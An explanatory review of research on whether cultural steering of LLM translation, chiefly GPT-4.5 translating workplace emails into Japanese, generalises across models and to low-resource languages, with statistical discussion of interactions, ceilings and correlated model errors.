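# Do findings about one language model hold for other models and for low-resource language pairs?

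## What it means for a finding to carry over to other models and language pairs

Many people now use large language models, computer programs that produce text, to translate emails, documents and chat messages. Testing translations with human readers takes time and money, so a study often covers one model and one pair of languages. For instance, *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on translating five workplace emails from English into Japanese. Japanese readers found the translations more appropriate when the prompt described the recipient.

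Tenzer and colleagues think the result probably holds for other models, since earlier research found that many models perform similarly. They add that less capable models may show even larger effects. They also expect that a short mention of the reader's culture will not be enough for languages with little training text. All three guesses are reasonable, but the study could not test any of them because it covered only one model and one target language.

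### Basic terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. To answer a user, the trained model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the answer is complete. The prompt is the text that the user or an application supplies at the start, usually an instruction, the passage to translate and perhaps some background. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so one extra line in a prompt can change the wording of the whole answer.

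A translation direction runs from a source language to a target language, so English to Khmer and Khmer to English are two directions of the same language pair. A model may translate much better in one direction than the other, because understanding a Khmer sentence and writing one are different tasks. High-resource languages have a lot of text available for training, especially text with translations, while low-resource languages have little. There is no agreed line between them. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) sorted languages into five tiers, and other studies set their own thresholds.

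Cultural steering is any change to the prompt, or to the model's internal state while it runs, that is meant to fit the output to a named culture. An audience-targeted prompt names only the recipient's culture and role, such as a Japanese supervisor. An instructional prompt also states the norms to follow, such as which honorific to attach to a surname. The steering effect is a model's score with steering minus its score without.

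Human raters or software can score a translation. BLEU and chrF++ measure how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation, BLEU by comparing words and chrF++ by comparing mostly short runs of characters. COMET is a trained model that predicts the rating a human would give. None of the three was built to check politeness, so a Japanese email with the right facts and the wrong level of deference could still score well. A high COMET score is therefore weak evidence that a translation is culturally appropriate.

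### Four senses of "similar"

When researchers write that models perform similarly, they usually mean that the models have equal average scores, which can hide large differences between languages. On the reasoning tests that Uppadhyay and colleagues ran in up to 62 languages, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B averaged 0.647 and Sarvam-105B averaged 0.648. But the Qwen model's scores in its best and worst languages differed by about as much as its average score, and the Sarvam model's by about half its average, so the averages are little help in choosing a model for one particular language.

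Two models can also be similar in that they make the same mistakes. If each gets 80 of 100 items right, they may fail on the same 20 items or on 20 different ones. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on about four of the same items. Error correlation is the overlap beyond what chance would produce.

A third sense is that models produce similar text. Two models may translate a sentence in nearly the same words, or give nearly the same answer to a question that has no correct answer. This is usually called homogeneity.

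A finding about cultural steering carries over to another model if both models respond in the same way to a change in the prompt. Testing this requires running each model twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new, and comparing how each model's output changed. Comparing scores, mistakes or wording requires only one run of each model.

Models with similar scores can respond differently to the same instruction. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, tested models on sentences from novels in 12 directions among English, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese and Russian. GPT-4o scored 4.96, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 5.00 and DeepSeek-V3.2 5.08 on a seven-point scale, averaged across five qualities. The researchers then asked for translations that would be natural and culturally appropriate for readers of the target language. Naturalness scores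 rose by 0.33 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for Gemini, but fell by 0.09 for DeepSeek.

Another model, GPT-5-nano, gave these scores. Its naturalness rankings matched human judgments about as well as two human annotators matched each other, but Yuan and colleagues compared the model with humans only after dropping translations on which the humans differed by more than two points. With such a judge, a shift of 0.1 points may be noise, but the 0.42-point gap between GPT-4o's response and DeepSeek's is less likely to be.

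Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, looked at the same question item by item. They gave eleven models 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another, and measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the alternatives. They then repeated the test with ten other system prompts, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. Under the original prompt, the squared correlation between GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's answer strengths was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the squared correlation between their shifts under the new prompts was only about 0.10, so GPT-4o's shift on a question was almost no help in predicting GPT-4.1's.

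Part of that contrast arises because two good models will both favour the correct answer most of the time, which alone produces a high correlation. In a related test, Chlenski and colleagues deleted sentences from the prompts of yes-or-no reading questions. Agreement was 0.72 on answers and 0.45 on shifts, but most of the gap disappeared when they compared only questions with the same correct answer. So the 0.84 probably overstates how alike the two GPT models are, though their shifts still match only weakly.

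There is also evidence that findings can partly carry over between models. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reworded test problems in 32 ways and measured how many correct answers were lost with each rewording. The size of the loss varied a lot between models, but the ranking of rewordings from mild to harmful was largely the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 over 28 pairs of models. If cultural prompts behave like this, a study on one model could show which of several prompts is best for other models too, though not how much it would help them. This is only a possibility, because harmful rewordings are quite different from cultural instructions.

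### A result as a sum of effects

Simple algebra shows why a tie in scores leaves the response open. Keep English as the source language, and write the score of model *m* translating into language *l* as

$$y = \mu + M_m + L_l + (ML)_{ml} + s\,[\,S + (SM)_m + (SL)_l + (SML)_{ml}\,]$$

Here *s* is 1 with cultural steering and 0 without, and *μ* is the overall average without steering. The model effect, *M*, is how far this model lies above or below that average, and *L* is the same for the language. *S* is the average steering effect. The terms with two or three letters are interactions. For example, *(SM)* is the extra gain or loss from steering that is specific to one model.

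The effect of steering is the score with steering minus the score without it, which equals *S + (SM) + (SL) + (SML)*. None of these terms appears in the unsteered score, so two models can have the same scores on every unsteered test while their steering effects differ by any amount. A finding about steering carries over when the three interactions, *(SM)*, *(SL)* and *(SML)*, are small compared with *S*.

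The following numbers are invented. Two models translate into two languages, and readers rate cultural fit from 0 to 100.

| Model | Target language | Without steering | With steering | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Japanese | 70 | 82 | +12 |
| A | Khmer | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| B | Japanese | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| B | Khmer | 50 | 46 | −4 |

Without steering, the models are indistinguishable. Steering adds 6 points on average. The gain is 4 points higher for Model A and 4 lower for Model B, and 4 points higher for Japanese and 4 lower for Khmer. Each combination of model and language then differs from the sum of these effects by 2 points in either direction. A researcher who tested only Model A on Japanese would report a gain of 12 but could not separate it into these parts, because a universal effect of 12 with no interactions would produce the same result. Testing Model B on Japanese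 as well would show that the gain differs between models, but the researcher would have to test Model B on Khmer to find that steering lowers the score there.

A technique that helps one model can hurt another. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), two prompting techniques improved GPT-5-Thinking's results on a planning task but worsened those of GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers tuned prompts on one model and tried them on another. Average accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 of 49 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

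Uppadhyay and colleagues fitted an equation of this type, without a steering term, to real scores from seven models. The interaction between model and language accounted for 7% of the variation on tests of understanding and 9% on tests of reasoning, typically about five points of accuracy either way. This is the *(ML)* term, which cancels out in the subtraction, and it gives no estimate of the interactions with steering. Interactions can be large. In the same analysis, the interaction between model and benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) accounted for 46% of the variation on reasoning tests, compared with 13% for the model alone.

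Measuring an interaction, the difference between two steering effects, takes more data than measuring one steering effect. A steering effect is the difference between two scores, so an interaction involves four. If each score has independent random error of the same size, the estimate of the interaction has twice the variance. Detecting an interaction half as large as the steering effect, with equal confidence, would then take eight times as many texts in each condition, so a handful of emails is too few, even with several models.

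### Ceilings and floors

The guess that weaker models show larger effects assumes that they have more room to improve. A translation that already scores 6.8 out of 7 can gain at most 0.2 from a better prompt. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) defines this room to improve, or headroom, as the best score that any change of prompt could reach, minus the current score. Finding a better prompt proves that some headroom existed, but because the best reachable score is generally unknown, a failed search is only weak evidence that there was none.

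An effect can also look small because the model does what the prompt asks even without being told to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured the benefit of telling models to reason in writing before they answer. Many models do so even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, so their score "without" reasoning includes part of the benefit. On competition mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points when the comparison prompt only asked for the answer alone, and 16.0 points when the researchers also wrote the start of the comparison answer and cut it off after a few words.

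The choice of baseline can determine whether weak or strong models seem to benefit more. Ariel and colleagues tested 29 models on grade-school mathematics. Models with lower baseline scores tended to gain more when the researchers only requested a bare answer, but tended to gain less when the researchers forced one. Translation could easily show the same pattern. Steering will have a small effect on a model that already adds Japanese honorifics under a plain instruction to translate, even though the model handles the norms well.

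Added instructions can also fail to help because a model is too weak to use them, which is called a floor effect. Naming a Khmer supervisor as the reader can help only if the model has learned something usable about how Khmer employees address their superiors. Very weak models may also handle the added instructions badly. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) includes tests of small models that take both images and text. For those with fewer than two billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), instructions to reason step by step lowered accuracy, by as much as 23.5 percentage points on a vocabulary task. More of their answers were also in a form that the scoring software could not parse.

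Ceilings and floors together can make the gain from steering largest for middling models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that steering closes some share of the gap between a model's score and 100. A weak model that scores 40 and closes a tenth of its gap gains 6 points. A middling model that scores 70 and closes half gains 15, and a strong one that scores 95 and closes nine tenths gains 4.5. Moving from a stronger model to a weaker one might therefore raise or lower the steering effect, depending on how the two models score without steering.

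The naturalness scores in Yuan and colleagues fit the hump-shaped pattern only loosely. The prompt for culturally appropriate translation added 0.06 for Mixtral-8x7B, which started lowest at 3.38, and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-14B, which started at 4.27. GPT-4o started at 4.61 and gained the most. But Qwen3-8B, which started at 4.25, gained only 0.04, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 4.80, even though that is well below the top of the seven-point scale.

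Outside translation, the starting score has also been a poor predictor of improvement. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.047, close to none, between headroom and the gain from a better prompt. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen3 model and found no evidence that a higher starting accuracy reliably brings larger gains. A model's general capability is therefore an unreliable predictor of whether its steering effect will be larger or smaller.

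Running both kinds of cultural prompt would help to distinguish a ceiling effect from a floor effect. If a model does not know the norms, an audience-targeted prompt should do little, and an instructional prompt should do more because it supplies them. If the model is already near a ceiling, neither prompt should add much.

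## Experiments on culturally adapted translation

### Five emails and three prompts

Employees of a large technology company wrote the five English emails, each from a subordinate to a supervisor. The sender asks for two more days to finish a report, declines an after-hours event, objects to an unrealistic timeline, apologises for sending wrong data, or thanks the supervisor for approving a proposal. In such emails, American employees usually state a request outright, while Japanese subordinates more often hint at it, use honorific forms and apologise for the trouble.

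Tenzer and colleagues had GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's leading model for writing, translate each email under three prompts. In the plain prompt, they asked only for a translation into Japanese. In the audience-targeted prompt, they told the model to act as an experienced translator who knows Japanese business etiquette, described the sender as an American subordinate and the recipient as a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite tone in line with Japanese norms. In the instructional prompt, they also explained those norms: writers address superiors by surname and job title, open and close with set phrases, sign with their full name, avoid direct refusals, and apologise more when they impose on someone.

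The authors conclude that users can improve a translation by adding "one straightforward line of cultural context". But their audience-targeted prompt was much longer than one line. It combined a role, a description of both people and a request for politeness, and we cannot tell from the experiment which of these made the difference.

### Changes in the wording

To see what the prompts changed, the lead author and a Japanese research assistant used a coding scheme from linguistics that covers formality, directness and mitigation (words that soften or strengthen the force of a message). Both coded the English emails and resolved their disagreements, and the assistant then coded the 15 translations. The table gives some of the counts, with related codes added together.

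| Feature | English emails | Plain prompt | Audience-targeted | Instructional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Explicit mention of who acts ("I", "you", "they") | 34 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Softening expressions | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Intensifying expressions | 7 | 7 | 15 | 13 |
| Seeking agreement in advance | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
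| Apology before the main point | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Forms of address changed most clearly. Under the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept first names and attached a general honorific such as *-san*. It switched to surnames under the audience-targeted prompt and used job titles only under the instructional prompt, which gave examples of them. First names reappear in the last column because the senders now sign with their full names.

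Tenzer and colleagues predicted that each of six categories would move towards Japanese norms in steps, from the plain prompt to the instructional one. They conclude that four did: forms of address, mentions of who acts, intensifying expressions, and supporting statements such as reasons and apologies. However, the counts for two of these four did not change in steps. Mentions of who acts had already vanished under the plain prompt, so the longer prompts could not reduce them further. Intensifying expressions doubled under the audience-targeted prompt and then fell slightly.

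The other two categories did not shift as predicted. Directness hardly changed, and the coders found only four to six relevant phrases in each set of emails. Softening expressions were rarest under the audience-targeted prompt. Their mix also changed, with self-deprecation appearing once under each of the shorter prompts and three times under the instructional one. With five emails, rewording a single sentence can noticeably change any of these totals.

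Adaptation can add an admission that the sender didn't make, as happened in the deadline email. The English sender explains that a colleague's dashboard is out of date and apologises for any inconvenience. Under the instructional prompt, GPT-4.5 added 私の確認不足 (*watashi no kakunin-busoku*), "my failure to check properly". This is good Japanese etiquette, but a supervisor who reads only the Japanese would think that the sender had admitted to a failure that the English doesn't mention.

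### Ratings by Japanese readers

Fifty native speakers of Japanese, recruited online, rated all 15 translations in random order without seeing the English. Each reader scored how appropriate the politeness, directness and formality were, then answered five questions about whether they would go along with the email. All scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
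| Plain | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Audience-targeted | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Instructional | 5.83 | 5.64 |

The prompt had a significant overall effect on appropriateness (p < 0.001). The audience-targeted prompt scored 0.20 points higher than the plain one (p = 0.008, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.35), and the instructional prompt scored 0.31 points higher than the plain one (p = 0.002, interval 0.10 to 0.52). The 0.11-point difference between the two cultural prompts was not significant (p = 0.33), so spelling out the norms may add nothing to the effect of naming the audience, or it may add as much again.

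Willingness to comply rose less, and only the instructional prompt produced a significant gain over the plain prompt (0.23 points, p = 0.011). The readers were imagining themselves as recipients, so the result reflects what they said they would do.

These effects are modest. A gain of 0.31 is a little over a third of the standard deviation between readers, and the plain translations already scored well above the middle of the scale. The standard deviations for appropriateness (0.83, 0.91 and 0.84) do not support the paper's claim that judgments clustered more tightly as the prompts became more detailed.

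The significance tests are also stronger evidence about other readers than about other emails. Tenzer and colleagues checked their result with a regression that allowed some emails to receive higher ratings than others but assumed that a prompt's benefit was the same for every email. The small p-values are therefore good evidence that other Japanese readers would prefer the adapted versions of these five emails. They are much weaker evidence about other emails, and weaker still about customer complaints or chat messages.

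### Three guesses about other models and languages

Tenzer and colleagues base their guess that other models would behave like GPT-4.5 on studies collected in a review by Feuerriegel, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), *Using natural language processing to analyse text data in behavioural science*. The review describes how behavioural scientists can analyse text with methods ranging from word lists to large language models, and discusses the trade-off between accuracy and ease of interpretation. In such work a model typically reads a passage and returns a label or a number, such as a rating of how angry the writer sounds. Two models that give the same labels could still respond differently to a cultural prompt, so the review offers little support for the guess.

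The authors' own reasons for choosing GPT-4.5 are also in tension with this. One was that earlier research, using survey questions about cultural values, had found models of the GPT-4 family to be the most culturally sensitive. If so, the models differed in cultural sensitivity, which is the respect that matters here.

The other two guesses can conflict. Tenzer and colleagues expect larger effects both in less capable models and in "those trained on data with fewer language backgrounds". A model trained on little Japanese should then respond strongly, but they also expect short cues to work only for languages well represented in a model's training data. Whether the two guesses conflict depends on why the model does badly.

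An audience-targeted prompt draws on what the model has already learned. If the training text included many emails to Japanese supervisors, the words "Japanese supervisor" make the phrases typical of those emails more likely. An instructional prompt puts the norms, and sometimes the phrases themselves, into the text that the model is continuing. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the norms that matter for an email. Under a plain prompt it applies a share *p* of the norms it knows, and an audience-targeted prompt raises that share to *p′*. The steering effect, measured as the extra share of all norms that the translation follows, is

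$$k\,(p' - p)$$

If the model can carry out a share *q* of the norms after reading them in an instructional prompt, the effect of that prompt is

$$q - k\,p$$

The following values are invented.

| Case | *k* | *p* | *p′* | *q* | Audience-targeted effect | Instructional effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, Japanese | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.27 | +0.45 |
| Weaker model that knows the norms but seldom applies them | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.54 | +0.72 |
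| Weaker model that knows few norms | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.12 | +0.40 |
| Strong model, Khmer, able to follow the instructions | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.09 | +0.45 |
| Strong model, Khmer, barely able to follow them | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

A weaker model gains more from an audience cue if it mainly fails to apply what it knows, and less if it lacks the knowledge. The short cue achieves little in the Khmer cases, as Tenzer and colleagues expect. They propose longer instructions or a model with more cultural training, but instructions help only if the model can turn them into correct Khmer. A rule such as "use the respectful verb" helps little if the model does not know the verb and the prompt does not list it.

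Someone also has to write such instructions. For the experiment, three experts in prompt writing and two native speakers who specialise in Japanese business communication refined the prompts. Users who need Khmer etiquette explained in a prompt are often the least able to write that explanation themselves.

### Other models translating into Japanese

Yuan and colleagues also included English to Japanese among the directions in which they tested their prompt for culturally appropriate translation. The sentences in their dataset, CanMT, contain culture-specific items such as foods, festivals, institutions and idioms. The English sources include *The Great Gatsby* and *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. The dataset has 103 sentences for English to Japanese.

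Their plain prompt gave the model the role of a professional translator. The cultural prompt, which they call "communicative", described an award-winning literary translator and allowed the model to reword idioms and cultural items as long as it kept the meaning. Like an audience-targeted prompt, it left the model to work out which norms applied. But it did not describe a particular reader, and a sentence from a novel is very different from a request to one's boss.

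GPT-5-nano scored five qualities. Contextual accuracy is whether the cultural item keeps the meaning the author intended, and cultural adaptation is whether it works for readers in the target culture. Functional equivalence is whether the translation has the same effect on the reader as the original, fidelity is whether it preserves the literal content, and naturalness is whether it reads fluently. The table shows how the communicative prompt changed the English-to-Japanese scores, calculated from the averages that Yuan and colleagues published.

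| Model | Overall score, plain prompt | Change overall | Change in naturalness | Change in cultural adaptation | Change in fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.00 | −0.09 | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.36 | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.52 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.08 | +0.34 | +0.33 | +0.28 | +0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning off) | 4.25 | +0.14 | +0.26 | 0.00 | +0.33 |
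| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.40 | +0.08 | +0.25 | +0.02 | −0.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.83 | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.22 | −0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.84 | −0.01 | +0.19 | −0.17 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 4.99 | +0.11 | +0.46 | +0.12 | −0.21 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 5.08 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.21 | −0.24 | −0.15 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The prompt made the Japanese more natural for eight of the eleven models, which gives some support for expecting GPT-4.5's result to hold for other models. Its overall effect was less consistent. The two models with the lowest starting scores got worse, and a middling model improved most. This pattern fits the idea that weak models are too limited to benefit and strong ones have little room to improve better than it fits the idea that weaker models gain most.

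Fidelity fell for nine of the eleven models. The invented "failure to check" in the Japanese email may therefore reflect a common trade-off, in which models translate a text less faithfully when told to adapt it. The Japanese readers could not penalise this because they never saw the original emails.

Small changes in the table are unreliable. Yuan and colleagues reran some models with the plain prompt and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero. GPT-4o's English-to-Japanese score rose from 4.99 to 5.24, more than twice the gain it got from the communicative prompt. DeepSeek's rose by 0.14 and Gemini's by 0.11. Random sampling cannot explain the changes for the Qwen, Llama and Mixtral models, because the researchers always took the most probable token. But each figure is still based on 103 sentences scored by an automatic judge, which agreed with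 human annotators less on cultural adaptation than on any other quality.

A single translation can also be unrepresentative. The researchers took the cases in which GPT-4o had scored poorly on contextual accuracy and generated two more translations of each. All three versions scored 3 or lower in only 49% of these cases. An experiment with one translation per email and prompt, like that of Tenzer and colleagues, may therefore partly measure chance variation in wording.

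Averages over all 12 directions give less evidence of cultural improvement than the Japanese results do. Across the same eleven models and a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before it answers, the communicative prompt raised naturalness by 0.14 points on average and lowered fidelity by 0.10. Cultural adaptation, the quality closest to the prompt's purpose, did not change on average, rising for seven of the twelve models and falling for five.

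The four Qwen2.5 models allow a fairer comparison of capability because they share a developer and a generation and differ mainly in size. Across all directions, their overall scores changed by +0.07, +0.11, −0.01 and +0.03, in order of increasing model size. The two smaller models gained slightly more, as Tenzer and colleagues would expect, but these differences are smaller than the shift in GPT-4o's score when only its temperature changed.

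One direction also distorts DeepSeek's average naturalness score. Nearly all of the 0.09-point fall in that average came from Chinese to Russian, where the score dropped from 4.69 to 3.69. The other eleven directions fell by only about 0.01 on average. GPT-4o's score for Chinese to Russian rose by 0.34. The difference may come from a real interaction between steering, model and language, or from a technical fault in one batch. The judge had to give a 1 or 2 to any translation that mixed languages, and if about 30 of DeepSeek's 95 Russian translations did so, that would explain the one-point drop.

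### Knowing a translation and using it

The shares *k* and *p* are hard to observe separately, but Yuan and colleagues came close to doing so. They had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about the cultural items, with one suitable translation and three misleading ones per question, and gave them to seven open models. They then compared each model's translations of sentences whose items it had identified correctly with its translations of the other sentences.

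Every model scored higher on cultural adaptation when it had the relevant knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B's score averaged 5.26 when it had answered all the questions correctly and 4.72 when it had not. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were 4.44 and 3.85. Some of this gap may arise because well-known items also appear in easier sentences.

Some translations were poor even when the model had picked the right answers in the quiz. In one Chinese sentence, the word 心眼, literally "heart-eye", describes women as stubborn. The model chose "stubbornness" in the quiz but then wrote that women "are all heart-eyed". Yuan and colleagues call this a knowledge-application gap. The quiz probably overstates the models' knowledge, because choosing among four options is easier than translating unaided and random guessing is right a quarter of the time, but this example is still hard to explain by a lack of knowledge alone.

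The researchers also tried to close the gap by having models first list the cultural items in a sentence, with explanations and recommended translations, and then translate with that list in the prompt. They report better contextual accuracy and cultural adaptation for all four models they tested. The size of the gain is unclear because the column headings could refer to either the two-step method or the earlier split by quiz answers. If they refer to the two-step method, contextual accuracy rose by about 0.7 to 0.8 points. If they refer to the quiz split, the gains were at most about 0.3 points and Llama-3-8B did not improve.

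If the method works, a longer prompt can help even when it contains nothing new to the model, so the success of an instructional prompt would not show that the model lacked the knowledge. GPT-4.5 had very likely already learned that Japanese employees address a section chief by title, and the examples in the prompt may have made it use the title. For a language the model has learned poorly, the same kind of prompt would also have to supply the missing knowledge.

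Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Machine Translation with Cultural Awareness*, found that large language models used external cultural knowledge better than neural machine translation systems, which are built only to translate. The advantage was clearest for cultural items that have no established translation in the target culture. This comparison favours instructional prompting with language models in general, but it does not show whether a weak language model benefits as much as a strong one.

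### Differences between models and between languages

If a study can cover only a few combinations of model and language, it helps to know whether the model or the language matters more. In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate five American-style marketing emails into 15 languages. For each language, five native speakers living in the relevant country or region rated the translations. The title comes from a Valentine's Day cheese advertisement with the subject line "Will you brie mine?". Models often translated the pun as "be my cheese", which is grammatical but no longer funny or romantic.

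On a scale from 0 to 3, overall quality ranged from 2.10 for GPT-5 to 1.09 for Aya Expanse 8B, a small open model from Cohere. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.97 and Mistral Medium 3.1 scored 1.84. Raters also scored 25 words and phrases separately. On these, the top three models had similar scores, with no statistically significant differences.

Van Doren and colleagues used a regression on the phrase ratings to estimate how each model, language and type of phrase shifts the odds of a worse rating. On the log-odds scale, where lower is better, models ranged from −2.60 for Claude Sonnet 4 to −0.69 for Aya, and languages from −3.37 for Taiwanese Mandarin to −1.24 for Hindi. The gap between best and worst is slightly larger for languages (2.13) than for models (1.91).

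That comparison exaggerates the differences between languages. Each language had its own five raters, so a strict group makes its language look badly translated. The same raters scored all seven models, so a strict rater lowered every model's score alike. The standard error is therefore about 0.47 for a comparison of two languages, compared with 0.15 for two models. Only eight of the 105 pairs of languages differed significantly, and all eight involved Mandarin.

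The standard deviation, which uses all the estimates and not just the extremes, is 0.66 for the models and 0.55 for the languages. Subtracting the variation expected from the standard errors alone leaves the model figure almost unchanged and lowers the language figure to about 0.43. Models therefore probably differed somewhat more than languages, although one unusually weak model accounts for much of the spread among models.

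The type of phrase mattered at least as much. Holidays and cultural concepts averaged about 2.2 out of 3, idioms 1.65 and puns 1.45. Yuan and colleagues also found that, of their five types of cultural item, idioms, proverbs and similar expressions scored lowest, while place names and other geographical terms scored highest. A result about honorifics in office emails may therefore not hold for advertising, even with the same language and model.

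In CanMT, scores differed more between models than between target languages. Translating from English, its 17 general-purpose language models averaged 4.67 into Spanish, 4.47 into Japanese and 4.89 into Chinese, a range of 0.42 points. Individual models' averages across the three targets ran from 3.54 to 5.19, a range of 1.65 points. The sentences may have differed between targets. All three targets are also high-resource languages, so this comparison probably understates how much languages can differ.

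In both studies, the weaker models varied more from language to language. Mixtral-8x7B scored 4.47 when translating into Spanish and 3.00 into Japanese, while GPT-4o scored 4.74 and 4.99. In the marketing emails, Aya's overall ratings were 0.32 in Afrikaans, 0.16 in Swahili and 0.15 in Urdu, compared with an average of about 1.3 in the other twelve languages. Aya's results could reflect its small size or the choice of languages in its training, and the study cannot separate the two.

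Across all seven models, by contrast, the phrase ratings for Swahili were almost identical to those for Mexican Spanish. The Kenyan and Mexican raters may have had different standards, so the similar ratings don't show that the models translate equally well into both. The regression also had no term for the interaction between model and language, so it averaged Aya's sharp drop in Swahili with the results of stronger models. That average is of little use for choosing a small model for Swahili.

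### Formality in low-resource languages

Van Doren and colleagues used a single prompt to request a translation "for use in" the given language and country. This wording hints only faintly at the audience, and they did not test a prompt without it, so the study cannot measure the effect of steering. Their raters judged style and suitability for the audience in general, and did not score honorifics or forms of address separately. The results for Swahili or Urdu therefore cannot show whether a model would choose the right level of deference when asked.

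None of these studies varied the prompt, the model's capability and the language's resource level together. Tenzer and colleagues varied only the prompt. Yuan and colleagues varied the prompt and the model across five high-resource languages, and Van Doren and colleagues varied the model and the language under one prompt. These experiments therefore only partially tested the expectation that weaker models respond more strongly, and the results were inconclusive. They did not test the expectation that short cues fail in low-resource languages.

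Better translation also may not bring better control of formality. In a 2024 study cited by Van Doren and colleagues, *The fine-tuning paradox*, Stap and colleagues fine-tuned language models on texts paired with their translations. COMET scores rose, but the models became worse at adjusting formality on request. Such training is an obvious remedy for a language pair that a model handles badly. A developer who used it to improve English to Khmer could end up with translations that are more accurate but adapt less to a prompt about a Khmer supervisor.

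## Comparisons of many models' scores and mistakes

Leaderboards rank models by their scores on fixed sets of questions, and some also publish each model's answer to every question. Researchers can use these answers to check whether two models with the same score fail on the same questions. This is relevant to Tenzer and colleagues' guess that their result holds for other models.

### Agreement on wrong answers

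Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed three sets of answers. The first, from a leaderboard run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The second, from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, covered 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They also rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings themselves.

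Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so that agreement on correct answers wouldn't count, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong option. A four-option question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
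|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

Résumé ratings have no wrong options, so the researchers subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences across models. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Some of this correlation comes from the subtraction itself, because an unusual human rating shifts both models' apparent errors in the same direction.

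A shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points on HELM, and had no significant effect on the résumé ratings. A shared base architecture, which the researchers could identify only for the Hugging Face models, added 7.6 points. Accuracy mattered much more on HELM than on Hugging Face. On HELM, the regression predicts that two models from different developers will agree on 74% of their joint errors if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and on 52% if both are one standard deviation below. On Hugging Face, the predictions are 45% and 39%, and a pair with one strong and one weak model is predicted to agree least, at 38%.

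Models from different companies can behave alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models, but such close agreement suggests a common origin. A study of models from two companies may therefore test less variety than it seems to.

### How often two models fail together

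The share of matching wrong answers does not show how often two models fail on the same item. They could rarely fail together and still choose the same wrong option whenever they did. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the rate of joint failure. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two error rates, and *ρ* for the correlation between the models' errors, counting each item as 1 if the model fails and 0 if it does not. Then

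$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Unrelated errors would overlap at the rate *p*₁*p*₂. Each square root is the standard deviation of one model's errors. Multiplying the two square roots together and then by the correlation gives the covariance, which is the overlap beyond *p*₁*p*₂.

Suppose two models each fail on 20% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. If their errors were unrelated, both would fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items. The standard deviation of each model's errors is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so the correlation adds 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points, and both models fail on 10.4% of items. When one model fails, the other also fails 52% of the time instead of 20%. The overlap is large, but almost half of each model's failures are still unshared.

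When two models differ in accuracy, the correlation between their errors can be modest even if the weaker model fails on every item that the stronger one misses. For example, if one model fails on 5% of items and the other on 20%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.46.

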